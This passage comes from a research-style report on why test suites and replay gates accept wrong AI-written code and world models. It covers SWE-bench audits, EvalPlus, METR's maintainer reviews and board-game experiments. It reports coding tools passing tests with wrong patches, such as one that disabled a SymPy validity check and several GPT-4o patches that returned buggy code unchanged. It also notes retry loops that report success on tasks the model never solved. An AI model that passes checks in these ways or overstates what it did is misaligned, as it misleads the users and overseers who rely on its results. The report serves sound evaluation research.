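Some of the methods explored several possible repairs and ranked the resulting domains mainly by how many good plans failed in them. This raised GPT-5 mini's averages slightly but usually produced fewer perfect domains than following one randomly chosen piece of feedback at a time. The ranking may be partly responsible, since a domain with fault C would get the best possible rank.

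The good plans and landmarks in this experiment came from the reference domains, so the gains depend on information that a new project might not have. Oswald and colleagues think landmarks could still make the method easier for non-experts to use. Someone who can't write PDDL may well know that the robot has to go back for the second box.

### When a different model isn't a wrong one

The same problem arises with world models written as ordinary programs. Djaffal and colleagues ran a mechanical audit on generated games. Like a planner, the audit uses only the model it is given, so it can't check whether the real game has a given action. Of the 134 games that passed, only 28 exactly matched the researchers' own versions.

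To measure partial matches, the researchers calculated two shares. Coverage is the share of the reference game's structure that the generated game reproduces, and precision is the share of the generated game's structure that the reference supports. The F1 score combines them:

F1 = 2 × coverage × precision / (coverage + precision).

A game scores close to 1 only if its precision and coverage are both high. The mean score was 0.366, and half the games scored below about 0.18. All five language models had lower precision than coverage, so they tended to add structure more than omit it. Claude Opus 5's games all passed the audit, but their average precision was only 0.142. One of its versions of the bidding game, with the invented bid levels, had 101 states.

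A low score doesn't prove that a game is wrong, because one programmer might reasonably use a single state for "both players have bid" while another uses separate states for who bid first. Djaffal and colleagues tried their scoring method on ten small models they had written by hand, which should all have scored close to 1. One scored 0.68 because it divided situations more finely than the reference did. Scores also depend on the method. The main method gave the five language models' games averages between 0.17 and 0.50, while a simpler method that compares counts of features gave the same games averages between 0.52 and 0.82.

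The score can also be too high. It covers only the first three moves of each game, so it misses any difference that appears later. In an earlier trial, a generated game had a plausible structure but gave players the wrong rewards.

The invented bid levels are an error no matter how a game divides up its states, so the audit does produce false passes. But we can't tell from the scores how many of the other 106 games are also false passes. Planning a strategy in each generated game and trying it under the reference rules would be a more direct test, similar to the plan exchange for PDDL. Djaffal and colleagues leave testing such strategies to future work.

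## Why do wrong programs pass fixed test suites?

A planner uses only the planning model, but a fixed test suite also has expected outputs that someone worked out separately. These outputs can show that a program doesn't do what its users want, even if the program is self-consistent. However, the suite checks only the inputs on its list, and only the parts of each result that its author chose to compare.

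### Inputs that nobody tried

Take the function from earlier that should return the largest whole number smaller than n that divides n evenly. Suppose a language model wrote this version, where // means "divide and round down":

```
def largest_divisor(n: int) -> int:
    return n // 2
```

This is right for every even number. For 10 it returns 5, and for 100 it returns 50. It is also right for 3, but for 15 it returns 7 instead of 5. The function would pass a suite with the inputs 2, 3, 10 and 100, and adding a thousand more even numbers wouldn't expose the mistake.

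Programmers often measure coverage, the share of a program's code that runs during the tests. Low coverage is a useful warning, but a program can still be wrong when coverage is high. For example, any single test of this function runs all of its code, so one test gives full coverage.

*UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) gives a real example from seaborn, a Python library for drawing charts. Seaborn has a function that fits a curve to a set of points, and its developers wanted it to handle missing data. An IBM coding agent wrote a version that removed missing values from the lists of x and y coordinates separately, then stopped with an error if the lists had different lengths. This version passed the only test for the feature, which had missing values in both lists, but it failed when only x had a missing value.

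### Results that nobody compared

A test can use the right input and still miss an error if it checks too little of what the program did. Chong, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs be Effective Code Contributors?*, describe a memory leak in libhl, a C library. To fix it, a function had to release its hold on some data in two places, but GPT-4o's patch did so in only one. The missing release doesn't change the function's result, so a test that compares only results can't detect it. To detect it, a test would have to check how much memory the program still holds or run the function until memory runs out.

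### Tests written for one solution

Developers usually write tests alongside their own solution, to catch the mistakes that solution is likely to contain. A language model may solve the problem in another way and make different mistakes, which those tests can miss.

*Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) gives an example from SymPy, a Python library for algebra. SymPy refuses to create points with imaginary coordinates, but under one setting it also refused ordinary points. The developers corrected the check for imaginary numbers. A coding tool called CodeStory instead turned the check off under that setting. This passed the tests because ordinary points now worked, but SymPy also accepted points with imaginary coordinates. The developers had little reason to test for this because their own solution kept the check.

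Tests like these can also fail correct programs. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives the example of a change to Pylint, a tool that checks Python code. The developers' solution included a new function named "get_annotation", and their tests import it by name. The task description doesn't give that name, so a correct program fails unless it happens to use the same one.

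### Choosing among many attempts

Language models can generate programs quickly, so many systems have a model write several and keep one that passes the tests. Suppose the model writes 100 programs for a task, 5 of them are right, and the tests accept every right program and reject 90% of the wrong ones. On average, 9.5 wrong programs pass along with the 5 right ones, so about two thirds of the programs that pass are wrong.

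In general, if p is the share of programs that are right and f is the share of wrong programs that the tests accept, then

share of passing programs that are right = p / (p + (1 − p) × f).

| Programs that are right | Passing programs that are right, if tests accept 10% of wrong ones | Passing programs that are right, if tests accept 1% of wrong ones |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 34% | 84% |
| 20% | 71% | 96% |
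| 50% | 91% | 99% |
| 80% | 98% | 99.8% |

The same tests are therefore much less reliable on tasks that are hard for the model. Writing 1,000 programs instead of 100 doesn't help, because the numbers of right and wrong programs that pass both grow tenfold. The calculation also assumes that the tests accept every right program, but *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), a study of repeated attempts, notes that tests can reject right programs as well as accept wrong ones. Rejecting some right programs would further lower the share of passing programs that are right.

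If the model can't solve a task at all, more attempts only raise the chance that a wrong program passes. Suppose each wrong program has a 10% chance of passing, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of 20 passes is 1 − 0.9^20, or 88%. A system that keeps trying until something passes will probably report success on a task it has never solved. In practice, programs by the same model often share mistakes, so the chance could be much higher or lower.

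Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) show in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* that false passes limit the accuracy of this method, however much computing power is available. Weaker models produced more false passes on HumanEval and MBPP, the collections of short problems used in the type-checking study above. Repeated attempts therefore couldn't make a weak model as accurate as a sufficiently strong one was in a single attempt. When the researchers penalized false passes, the best number of attempts was often below 10, probably because easy tasks pass early and later attempts go to tasks where a pass is more likely to be luck.

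### Adding more tests to HumanEval

HumanEval has 164 tasks, each asking for one Python function, with an average of 9.6 tests per task. In 2023, Liu, Xia and colleagues, in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, built a system called EvalPlus to find out how many wrong programs these tests accept. It created new inputs for each task in three steps:

- ChatGPT read a reference solution and some of the existing inputs, then wrote about 30 new inputs meant to cover difficult cases.
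- A simpler program made small changes to those inputs, such as adding 1 to a number or repeating an item in a list, to produce about 1,000 more.
- The system discarded invalid inputs, such as a negative number where the task requires a positive one. The researchers wrote explicit rules for 83 of the tasks.

The added tests, whose expected outputs came from running the reference solution, raised the average number of tests per task from 9.6 to 764.1. GPT-4's score fell from 88.4% to 76.2%, so about one in seven of the programs that had passed were wrong. ChatGPT's score fell from 73.2% to 63.4%. Two open models that had scored no higher than ChatGPT on the original tests scored above it on the expanded set.

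One of ChatGPT's wrong programs was supposed to return the items that two lists have in common, in sorted order. It sorted them but then converted the result to a set, a Python collection that doesn't preserve order. The answers to the original tests contained numbers such as 2 and 3, which happened to come out in order anyway. When both lists were 6, 8, 1, the program returned 8, 1, 6.

The choice of tests mattered more than the number. Liu and colleagues picked about 16 tests per task from the full set, and GPT-4 scored 78.0% on them, close to its score on all 764. They also chose tests by coverage alone, keeping just enough to run every branch of the reference solution (each way that a decision in the code can go). GPT-4 scored 86.0% on these tests, about 11 per task, so they missed most of the errors that the full set caught. Tests that had caught other models' wrong programs worked much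 better, and GPT-4 scored 78.7% on about 14 of those per task.

The expected outputs can be wrong too. Liu and colleagues found faults in 18 of HumanEval's 164 reference solutions. Ten had logic errors, five mishandled unusual inputs such as an empty list, and three were too slow. The solution to a date-checking problem rejected 31 December 1999 because a missing pair of brackets made it apply a 30-day limit to every month. None of the original tests revealed this. The researchers had to rewrite and test all the reference solutions before relying on their new expected outputs.

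### Patches that pass SWE-bench

Most programming work involves changing a large existing program, not writing a single function. SWE-bench, a 2023 benchmark, takes its 2,294 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task gives the model a project's code and an issue, which is a report of a bug or a request for a feature. The tests, which the model doesn't see, come from the pull request (a set of changes submitted for review) that resolved the issue. Some tests fail on the old code and should pass once the issue is resolved, and others check that existing features still work.

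SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 of these tasks, which OpenAI selected in 2024 after software developers had checked the descriptions and tests. Most of the audits below concern this set. They use different methods to judge whether a passing patch is correct.

SWE-bench runs only the test files that the developers changed in their pull request. Wang and colleagues took 877 passing patches from three coding tools and ran all the test files in each project. They found that 7.8% of the patches failed a test that the developers' own patch passed. One of the failing patches changed how the web framework Django encodes session data, so an existing function could no longer decode it. The test for that function was in a file that SWE-bench didn't run.

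The researchers then used a method called PatchDiff to look for errors that even the full set of tests would miss. PatchDiff gave a language model the developers' patch and the tool's patch, and prompted it to write a test that only one of them would pass. It ran each test 20 times with each patch to remove tests that gave inconsistent results. PatchDiff found a difference in behaviour for 29.6% of the passing patches.

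PatchDiff isn't a fixed test suite, because its tests depend on the patch. CoverUp uses the same language model but writes tests to run as much of the code as possible. In a comparison on 133 patches, PatchDiff found 56 that behaved differently from the developers' version. CoverUp found none, partly because it managed to write tests for only 40 of the patches.

A patch that behaves differently from the developers' fix isn't necessarily wrong. Wang and colleagues examined 77 such patches and judged 22 wrong and 4 right. They couldn't decide about the other 51 because the issue didn't specify what the program should do. In one case, the tool had to fix a crash that occurred when saving a chart. After its fix, a saved chart had no canvas (the surface it is drawn on) when loaded again, whereas the developers' version kept one. Nothing in the issue indicated whether a loaded chart should have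 a canvas.

Wang and colleagues estimate from this sample, and from the patches that failed the full set of tests, that 11% of passing patches are wrong, which would make the tools' scores about 6 points too high on average. The estimate includes only patches that are clearly wrong, so the true figure could be much higher if many of the undecided ones are wrong too. Half of the 22 wrong patches had passed every test the developers wrote.

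Yu and colleagues, who found the seaborn example, took a similar approach in UTBoost. They had GPT-4o write extra tests for each issue, then investigated every case where the developers' patch and an agent's patch gave different results. They found 26 tasks in SWE-bench Verified with inadequate tests, and 92 of the 584 passing patches on those tasks (15.7%) were wrong. In SWE-bench Lite, a separate set of 300 tasks, they found 23 tasks with inadequate tests, where 170 of the 599 passing patches (28.4%) were wrong.

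Some false passes came from errors in reading the test results. SWE-bench uses a small program to read the results from a log, and it misread any result that ran over more than one line. In one case, it recorded part of a comment as the name of a test. After correcting the program, Yu and colleagues found 79 patches in SWE-bench Verified that should have failed. The correction and the extra tests together revealed 345 wrong patches across the two sets. Amazon's coding agent had led the SWE-bench Verified rankings with 55.0%, ahead of an agent called devlo with 54.2%. After the corrections, both scored 53.6%.

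Both studies included an agent called OpenHands, which originally scored 53.0%. UTBoost's corrections reduced its score to 51.8%, but running all the developers' tests reduced it to 49.2%. Each method misses errors that another finds, so passing an audit doesn't show that a patch is right. Both studies also relied on the developers' patches, which existed only because people had already solved the tasks.

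### Why OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified

By early 2026, false alarms had become a more pressing problem for OpenAI. The best score on SWE-bench Verified had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and the company wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model did not consistently solve over 64 attempts.

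The engineers found serious faults in 59.4% of these tasks. In 35.5%, the tests required details of one particular solution, as in the Pylint example. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description didn't mention. One SymPy task describes a single bug, but its tests come from a pull request that fixed three, so a model could do exactly what the description asked and still fail.

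The faulty tasks make up about 16% of the whole benchmark, so they could account for most of the 19% that the best model failed. Faulty tasks are probably less common among those that models usually solve, since OpenAI deliberately chose tasks that models had trouble with.

OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the tasks and solutions during training. In one Django task, the tests require a setting named "edit_only", which the description doesn't ask for. GPT-5.2 solved the task after recalling that a later version of Django had introduced this setting. The program was right, but passing the tests is weak evidence that the model could have solved an unfamiliar problem.

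OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro.

### Whether maintainers would accept the code

METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) compared test results with the decisions of people who maintain real projects. METR, which evaluates AI systems, recruited four maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified. They reviewed 296 patches by five models, the newest of which were GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The tests had been passed by 265 patches and failed by 31. The maintainers weren't told whether a person or a model had written each patch.

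The maintainers also reviewed 47 patches written by people and accepted only 68% of them, although all 47 had gone into the real projects. METR therefore divided the models' acceptance rates by 0.68, so a rate of 34% would become an adjusted score of 50%. Even the adjusted scores were about 24 points lower on average than the models' test scores. Roughly half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been accepted.

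Some of the rejected patches were false passes that failed to solve the problem or broke other code, but the maintainers rejected others because they were too long or didn't follow the project's style. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mostly in code quality, which the tests don't measure. Human developers can also usually revise a patch after a review, whereas the models had only one attempt. METR thinks that better instructions could solve many of the remaining problems.

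The maintainers' reviews suggest that false alarms are rare. Among the patches that had failed the tests, METR found valid work on only one of 27 issues. This seems to conflict with OpenAI's audit, but OpenAI picked tasks that a strong model often failed. METR's 31 patches included work by weaker models, whose failures were probably more often due to real mistakes. As models improve, faulty tests will probably cause a larger share of the remaining failures.

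### When no test covers the change

The tests in SWE-bench check for the change the issue asks for, but many projects don't add a test for every bug they fix. Chong and colleagues studied 212 small changes to eight open-source projects written mostly in C. They gave three models the developers' description of each change, the name of the function and the file that contained it. Each model had one attempt. The researchers ran the project's test suite where they could, and two PhD students then inspected every patch by hand.

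The researchers could test 143 of GPT-4o's 212 patches, and 124 of those (86.7%) passed. But the students judged only 69 of the 212 correct. The table covers the seven projects that had a test suite. Some of the patches judged correct may have failed the tests or had no suite to run, so the last column gives the minimum number of incorrect patches that passed.

| Project | Changes | GPT-4o patches that passed | GPT-4o patches judged correct | False passes, at least |
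|---|---|---|---|---|
| FFmpeg | 75 | 56 | 10 | 46 |
| wolfSSL | 22 | 17 | 3 | 14 |
| Collections-C | 20 | 16 | 12 | 4 |
| jansson | 20 | 15 | 12 | 3 |
| libhl | 20 | 13 | 11 | 2 |
| packcc | 5 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Bison | 24 | 5 | 10 | 0 |

At least 69 of the 124 passing patches, or 56%, were therefore wrong. Most of these were for FFmpeg, which processes audio and video, and wolfSSL, which encrypts internet connections. No patch that the researchers tested on either project failed the project's suite. For eight of the FFmpeg patches, GPT-4o returned the original function unchanged, with the bug still in it. Such a patch passes if the suite has no test for the bug, because the original code passes too.

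The two smaller models did worse overall. Ministral 3 passed 71.8% of the suites the researchers could run, but the students judged only 5.3% of its FFmpeg patches correct. GPT-4o is an old model, and newer ones would probably get more of these changes right, but the suites would still accept an unchanged function.

A project's existing tests are more useful when its behaviour isn't supposed to change, as in Bun's translation into Rust. A bug fix or a new feature needs at least one new test that the old code fails.

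### Newer benchmarks and models

SWE-bench Pro, which OpenAI had recommended, turned out to have similar faults. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and withdraws the recommendation. A review by AI agents, supervised by a researcher, found 200 broken tasks, and a separate review by engineers found 249.

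OpenAI counted inadequate tests, which let incomplete work pass, separately from tests that were too strict. The engineers judged inadequate tests to be the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agents' review. These percentages are shares of tasks, so they don't show how many passing programs were wrong. *SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, an independent audit of the whole benchmark, found that 15% to 24% of tasks were unsolvable because of unclear descriptions or overly narrow tests.

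VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reports on another audit, in which the company Datacurve found that SWE-bench Pro's tests gave the wrong verdict on roughly a third of the attempts it reviewed. That figure includes both wrong programs that passed and correct programs that failed. Datacurve has an interest in the result because it makes a rival benchmark, DeepSWE. GPT-5.5 scored 70% on DeepSWE, 16 points ahead of the next model, although the leading models often look close together on public rankings.

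None of these studies reports a separate false-pass rate for the strongest models of late 2026. On the same tasks and tests, a better model should produce fewer false passes because fewer of its programs are wrong. But people give better models harder work. If only 5% of a model's attempts at a hard task are correct, tests that accept one in ten wrong programs will pass more wrong programs than correct ones.

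## Why do recorded trajectories miss the errors that matter in use?

The expected outputs in a test suite can be wrong, because a person or a reference program has to supply them. For a world model, they can come from the real environment instead, if it is available. Someone acts in the environment, records what happens, and checks whether the generated program gives the same results. The recording is correct by definition, since the program is supposed to copy that environment. But it covers only the situations that came up while recording, and a planner that uses the program may encounter others.

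### Replaying recorded steps

*Generating Code World Models with Large Language Models* (Dainese, Alakuijala and colleagues, 2024) helped establish this kind of gate. Its system, GIF-MCTS, has a language model write Python simulators for 18 environments, ranging from simple control problems to a simulated humanoid robot. Each simulator's transition function returns the next state, a reward (a number that measures success) and whether the episode is over. For most environments, the researchers recorded only ten trajectories, five with random actions and five with better but imperfect ones.

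The gate gives the program each recorded state and action, then compares the three results with the recording. Over N recorded steps,

accuracy = (1/N) × Σ (next state matches + reward matches + ending matches) / 3,

where each term is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. A program counts as correct if its accuracy is 1. Otherwise the language model receives an example of a wrong prediction and tries again, until a program passes or the budget runs out.

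Replay would catch fault B in the robot domain, the fault that dropping a box never frees the hand. In any recording of a drop, the hand is free afterwards, but the faulty domain predicts that it isn't.

Fault C, which lets the robot pick up a box while already holding one, is harder to catch. The real robot never does this, so the faulty domain predicts every recorded step correctly. To catch the fault, the recording would also have to list which actions were possible in each state. The gate would then reject the domain at the first recorded state where the robot held one box and had another beside it.

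In *Code World Models for General Game Playing* (2025), by Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues, a Google DeepMind system plays five games with random moves and turns every recorded step into unit tests of the next state, the rewards, the legal moves and what each player can see. A language model then corrects its program until all the tests pass or it reaches a limit. *Mind-Studio* (2026) describes a newer system with a similar check, which uses recorded steps set aside for the purpose.

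### Accuracy and success in play

Dainese and colleagues also measured how well a planner did with each program. They scaled the results so that random actions score 0 and the same planner using the true environment scores 1. In environments with a limited choice of actions, GPT-4 Turbo's programs had an average accuracy of 0.91, but the planner scored 0.81. With continuous actions, such as how hard to push, the figures were 0.40 and 0.26.

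The planner's score matched the program's accuracy only when the program was perfect. Endings, especially successful ones, are rare in the recordings, and Dainese and colleagues attribute much of the gap to them. If the program gets endings wrong, the planner may never find the reward. In a separate monster-fighting game, planning with a program that had an accuracy of 0.64 did no better than taking random actions.

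Most of those programs had failed the gate, so we can't judge from their scores how far to trust one that passes. Lehrach and colleagues tested their finished programs on 10,000 new steps from games where each player either moved at random or used a planner with the true rules. Programs for tic-tac-toe, Connect Four and two newly invented board games predicted every step correctly. In three games with hidden information, programs that had reproduced all the recorded steps got between 0.2% and 1.9% of the new ones wrong.

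The programs for backgammon got about 0.07% of new steps wrong, but a planner using them lost 92% to 93% of its games against a planner with the true rules. This result doesn't fit Lehrach and colleagues' description of the two planners as similarly good in all five games without hidden information. Errors in the programs may have caused the losses, though they don't investigate this. The planner simulates thousands of continuations before each move, so even a rare error could affect many of its decisions.

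### Where a planner goes

A program can reproduce recordings without containing any rules. Schwoebel, Semenec and colleagues (2026), in *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models*, show this with a small simulation of a software team, whose state includes unfinished work, bugs and technical debt (shortcuts that cause trouble later). One of their programs stored 10,000 steps of random play and, for each new step, copied the result of the most similar stored one. It reproduced all eight test trajectories exactly, but correctly answered only 30% of a set of questions chosen to exercise every branch of the rules.

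Random play and planning lead to different states. A typical game planner uses Monte Carlo tree search, which tries many continuations in the world model and spends more time on the promising ones. It therefore concentrates on positions that skilled players reach, which random players may almost never reach.

A planner can also favour plans that the model overrates, because it keeps those with the best predicted results. Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, measured this in world models that are neural networks, not programs. In one task, an agent had to get through a door between two rooms. The planner's success rate peaked at 56% after 11 rounds of search and fell to 39% after 30, while the predicted results of its chosen plans kept improving.

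The effect was not universal across the 13 combinations of model, task and planner that Tian and colleagues tried. In seven, the final plan failed on 14% to 68% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved, but in the other six the figure was at most 8%. In the door task, they traced the failures to wrong position labels in the training data, yet the model's error on validation data looked normal.

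The same thing can happen when a program omits a rule. In *An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule* (2026), Aguilar Martín studied simulators of moving objects that left out features such as a wall. The planner ran into the omitted obstacle in every episode and lost nearly all the reward it could have earned. In one environment, random actions did better than the planner in all 100 comparisons.

### A rule that random games rarely reach

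The clearest measurements come from the board game study mentioned at the start, *When a Verified World Model Still Loses*. Aguilar Martín used army5x5a, a game invented by Lehrach and colleagues. It resembles chess on a five-by-five board, and a player wins by capturing the opponent's general. Aguilar Martín added a rule that if both generals are still alive after 100 moves, counting each player's moves separately, the player with more pieces wins.

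Random players usually blunder before the move limit. In two sets of measurements, they reached it in 3% and 7% of games, compared with 43% and 28% for a planner. Games that reach the limit are still draws if the players have equal numbers of pieces, which they often do. The new rule decided 76 of 3,000 random games, about 2.5%.

Let r be the chance that a random game reveals the rule. If the gate uses N independent games, the chance that it misses the rule is (1 − r)^N. With r = 0.0253, a gate of 40 games misses the rule about 36% of the time, and a gate of 200 games about 0.6% of the time. Getting that chance below 1% takes 180 games.

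How much a miss matters depends on the play cost, which is the drop in a player's average score when its world model lacks the rule. Multiplying the two gives what Aguilar Martín calls the danger law:

danger = play cost × (1 − r)^N.

This is an average over many generated programs. A single program either fails the gate and does no harm, or passes and does the full harm in play.

Aguilar Martín ran 4,800 games to measure how much a missing rule hurt play. In half, both planners had the true rules, and in the other half, one planner's model lacked the new rule. A win counted as 1 and a draw as ½. Planners with the true rules averaged 0.495, and those without the new rule averaged 0.404. The missing rule therefore lowered the average score by 0.091 (95% confidence interval 0.065 to 0.117). The incomplete model was right about at least 98% of the states its planner visited, so its accuracy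 score would not have revealed the problem.

The move limit affects how often random games reveal the rule. The table applies the law to four limits, assuming a loss of 9.1 percentage points in play for each.

| Move limit | Random games the rule decides | Chance that 40 games miss it | Chance that 200 games miss it | Average loss with 40 games | Average loss with 200 games |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
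| 60 | 10.7% | 1% | almost 0 | 0.1 points | almost 0 |
| 100 | 2.5% | 36% | 0.6% | 3.3 points | 0.05 points |
| 120 | 1.1% | 63% | 10% | 5.8 points | 0.9 points |
| 140 | 0.7% | 77% | 26% | 7.0 points | 2.4 points |

The formula for the chance of a miss is exact, but treating the play cost as constant is an approximation. It seems reasonable because when the study varied the move limit from 30 to 100, planners reached it about equally often, while random players reached it much less often at higher limits. The play cost can't exceed the share of games in which the planner uses the faulty part of its model, because in all other games the model's predictions are correct and the planner makes the same moves as it would with the true rules.

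### The same failure in generated programs

Aguilar Martín wrote the model that lacked the rule in those 4,800 games by hand, which kept everything else equal. The study then repeated the test with the generated programs mentioned at the start, which GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model, wrote from the incomplete rulebook. Nine of its 20 programs passed the gate. All nine did worse in play, by 11 to 19 percentage points, with an average of 15.4. The loss was probably larger than before because the generated programs had other small flaws too.

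The rule never came up in the recordings that those nine programs passed. It did come up in ten of the 20 cases, and the gate rejected the program every time. The remaining program failed because it got the basic game wrong. When the rulebook was complete, all 20 programs passed and lost only 2.4 points on average. So comparing each step with the truth worked well, and the false passes came from the choice of games.

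### Why more examples did not supply the missing rule

If a rule never appears in the recorded games, no method can learn it from them, because a program with the rule and a program without it give identical answers on every recorded step. An obvious remedy is to record more games, or to choose games where the rule matters.

More surprisingly, the language models failed to learn the rule even when it appeared in the examples. In one trial, Aguilar Martín supplied 54 real examples in which the rule decided the game and allowed 12 rounds of correction. The programs' accuracy stayed at 95.9%, and they still lacked the rule. Another trial used 120 examples built from artificial positions. The larger of the two models damaged the rest of its program while trying to fit them, and the program's accuracy fell to 0.4%. When the rulebook included the rule, the smaller model implemented it correctly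 on the first attempt.

The feedback may have been part of the problem. Error messages were cut off after 200 characters and didn't include the expected result, so the models had little chance of seeing what was wrong. Aguilar Martín fixed the messages and ran 12 more attempts, in which the models could see that a position they scored as a draw should have been a win. None of the 12 programs included the rule, although nine got almost everything else right.

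The models seem to have treated the rulebook as the authority. In a separate trial, Claude Sonnet noticed the mismatched positions but decided that its program "already matched the specification". Most of the evidence comes from GPT-5.4 models, with only a few attempts by models from two other families. Stronger models may do better, especially if they are told that the rulebook could be incomplete.

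More recordings can still expose an error without fixing it. In another trial, the incomplete program played against itself, and Aguilar Martín checked the positions it reached against the true rules. Some of these positions involved the missing rule, so accuracy fell below 100% and the program would have failed the gate.

Schwoebel and colleagues found that the choice of examples can matter more than their number. They gave a program 108 candidate rules for the software team simulation and had it eliminate any that conflicted with its observations. In two of five cases, random actions never narrowed the list to one rule. The way bugs depended on the team's technical debt showed only when the debt was high, and random actions rarely let it build up. When the program chose actions to separate the remaining candidates, it found the right rule in all five cases, after an average of about 11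 steps. But the program was guaranteed to have the right rule on its list, and the language models in the army5x5a study had no such guarantee.

### What a passed gate guarantees

A gate that finds no errors still limits how common they can be. Suppose a share q of random games would expose an error in the program. The chance that N games all miss it is (1 − q)^N, which is at most e^(−qN). If q were greater than ln(1/δ)/N, this chance would be less than δ. So if the program passes, we can say with confidence 1 − δ that

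q ≤ ln(1/δ)/N.

For 95% confidence, δ is 0.05 and ln(1/δ) is about 3. If a program passes 40 games, errors show up in at most 7.5% of random games. The limit falls to 1.5% for 200 games and 0.15% for 2,000. The bound doesn't depend on the size of the game, so it is useful for games with too many positions to list. Aguilar Martín proves it for programs that infer hidden information, but the same argument works for the rules of play.

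The bound holds only if the check detects every error that comes up in the test games, and if the program was finished before those games were drawn. The usual replay gate breaks the second condition, because the language model corrects its program using the same recordings that the program has to pass. A version of the bound covers this case, but it needs far more games than any of these studies used. When the real environment is available, a simple fix is to test the finished program on fresh games.

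More importantly, q is a share of random games. If each move offers b choices, random players follow a particular line of d moves with probability 1/b^d, while a skilled player might follow it every time. An error could therefore be up to b^d times as common in skilled play. In Leduc poker, a small game with up to three choices at each of eight moves, this factor could be as high as 6,561. After 8,000 random games, the bound for random play is about 0.04%. Multiplying that by 6,561 gives more than 100%, which puts no limit on the error rate in skilled play.

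### A program that passed 8,156 checks and won no games

Aguilar Martín invented a game called Beacon to show how bad this can get. Each of the two players has a secret type, 0 or 1. On each turn, one move is safe and the other loses at once. Which move is safe depends on the player's own type and on how many moves they have made, so players always know the safe move, and their moves reveal their type to the opponent. After eight safe moves each, both players guess the other's type. If only one player guesses right, that player wins. Otherwise the game is a draw.

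Two players moving at random reach the final round with probability (1/2)^16, or once in 65,536 games, while players who understand the game always reach it. Aguilar Martín wrote a program that inferred the opponent's type correctly until the final round, where it reversed its answer. In 2,000 random games, a gate compared the program's inferences with the truth 8,156 times and found no mismatches. The program then lost all 1,200 of its games against an opponent with a correct program, whereas two correct programs always draw.

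Replacing one of the 2,000 random games with a game played by a competent planner exposed the fault, producing four mismatches. This reference planner used the true rules, because errors in the program under test could have led it to avoid the positions that reveal them. Mixing in such games also extends the bound to skilled play. If a share λ of the games comes from the reference planner, errors can appear in at most ln(1/δ)/(λN) of that planner's games. The bound doesn't cover a planner that plays differently.

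The other successful check was a bounded adversarial search, which explored the true game's deepest positions first and compared the program's answers there. It found the fault after 17 positions and needed no reference planner. Beacon is an easy case for this search because every unsafe move ends the game, leaving only one line to follow. In most games the number of positions grows exponentially with depth, so a search that stops early may miss an error.

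Both checks resemble fixed tests with better inputs. They aren't strictly adaptive, because the program's answers don't affect which positions come next.

A gate can also miss errors about hidden information because it never compares what each player sees. In another experiment, GPT-5.4 wrote a version of tic-tac-toe in which neither player can see the centre square, but the instructions didn't mention which square was hidden. The program made every move correctly, so it passed a gate that compared only the full board before and after each move. However, the program was right about what the players could see just 2% of the time. More games of any kind would not have helped, because the gate needs a separate test of what each player sees, like the one Lehrach and colleagues include.

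### When recordings are enough

Aguilar Martín first looked for false passes in ordinary games with complete rules and found none. Two small GPT models each made five attempts at writing a program for each of three games, including army5x5a without the extra rule. Of the 30 programs, 23 passed a gate of 40 random games. For those 23, accuracy in positions that a planner reached was within 0.8 percentage points of accuracy in random play.

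Tic-tac-toe is small enough to check completely. Aguilar Martín compared a program that had passed the gate with the true rules in all 5,478 reachable positions and for all 16,167 possible moves, and found no errors that could affect play.

Rules that matter to skilled players often come up in random play too. Aguilar Martín tried five extra rules in Connect Four. Those with a strong effect on skilled play decided between 12% and 38% of random games, so a gate of 40 games would almost certainly reveal them. The extra rule in army5x5a was chosen because it was both rare and important, and the fault in Beacon was written by hand. We don't know how often such cases occur in practice. They seem most likely where skilled behaviour sustains something that random behaviour soon ends.

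A generated program can also be as useful for planning as the real environment. In a September 2026 study, Schwoebel and colleagues had a planner look three steps ahead in a generated version of their software team simulation, then carried out its choices under the true rules. Over 12 steps it scored 7.5, the same as when it planned with the true rules. A simple strategy without planning scored 5.0 and random actions scored 3.8. Planning scored 0 when a language model predicted each next state directly instead of writing a program.

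This gate checked that the program parsed, ran safely and kept certain invariants, without using recordings. The language model had received the complete rules. The planning result follows from the program being exactly right, which Schwoebel and colleagues established separately by comparing it with the true rules. The gate alone could not have shown this, since with a weaker language model it accepted every program, although none was right in every branch.

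The simulation was also simple. When Schwoebel and colleagues asked a small open model to write worlds with more interacting rules, its average accuracy fell from 100% with four rules to 53% with eight and 15% with 16. Larger models can probably handle more rules, but a fixed set of recordings is also more likely to miss a rule when the world has many.

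## How do adaptive unit tests find errors that a fixed list misses?

An adaptive unit test checks one small part of a program, such as a single function or one action in a planning domain, and uses each result to choose the next input.

### The testing loop

Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Property-Based Testing*, had an AI agent look for errors in popular Python packages. One error was in a function that splits a dictionary (a collection of labelled values) into chunks of a chosen size. The function returned the first chunk every time. Here is how an adaptive test could find this, with inputs made up for illustration:

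1. Propose a test. Joining the chunks should give back the original dictionary.
2. Run it, perhaps on a dictionary with one entry.
3. Read the outcome. The test passes, but the dictionary fitted into a single chunk.
4. Choose the next test. A dictionary with 20 entries and chunks of six needs several chunks. This time only six entries come back.
5. Shrink the failure. Try smaller dictionaries and keep any that still fail. The smallest has two entries, with one entry per chunk.
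6. Report the input, the result and the rule that the result broke.
7. Retest after the repair, with the failing input and the earlier ones, because a repair can break something else.

Agent2World uses a loop like this on generated world models.

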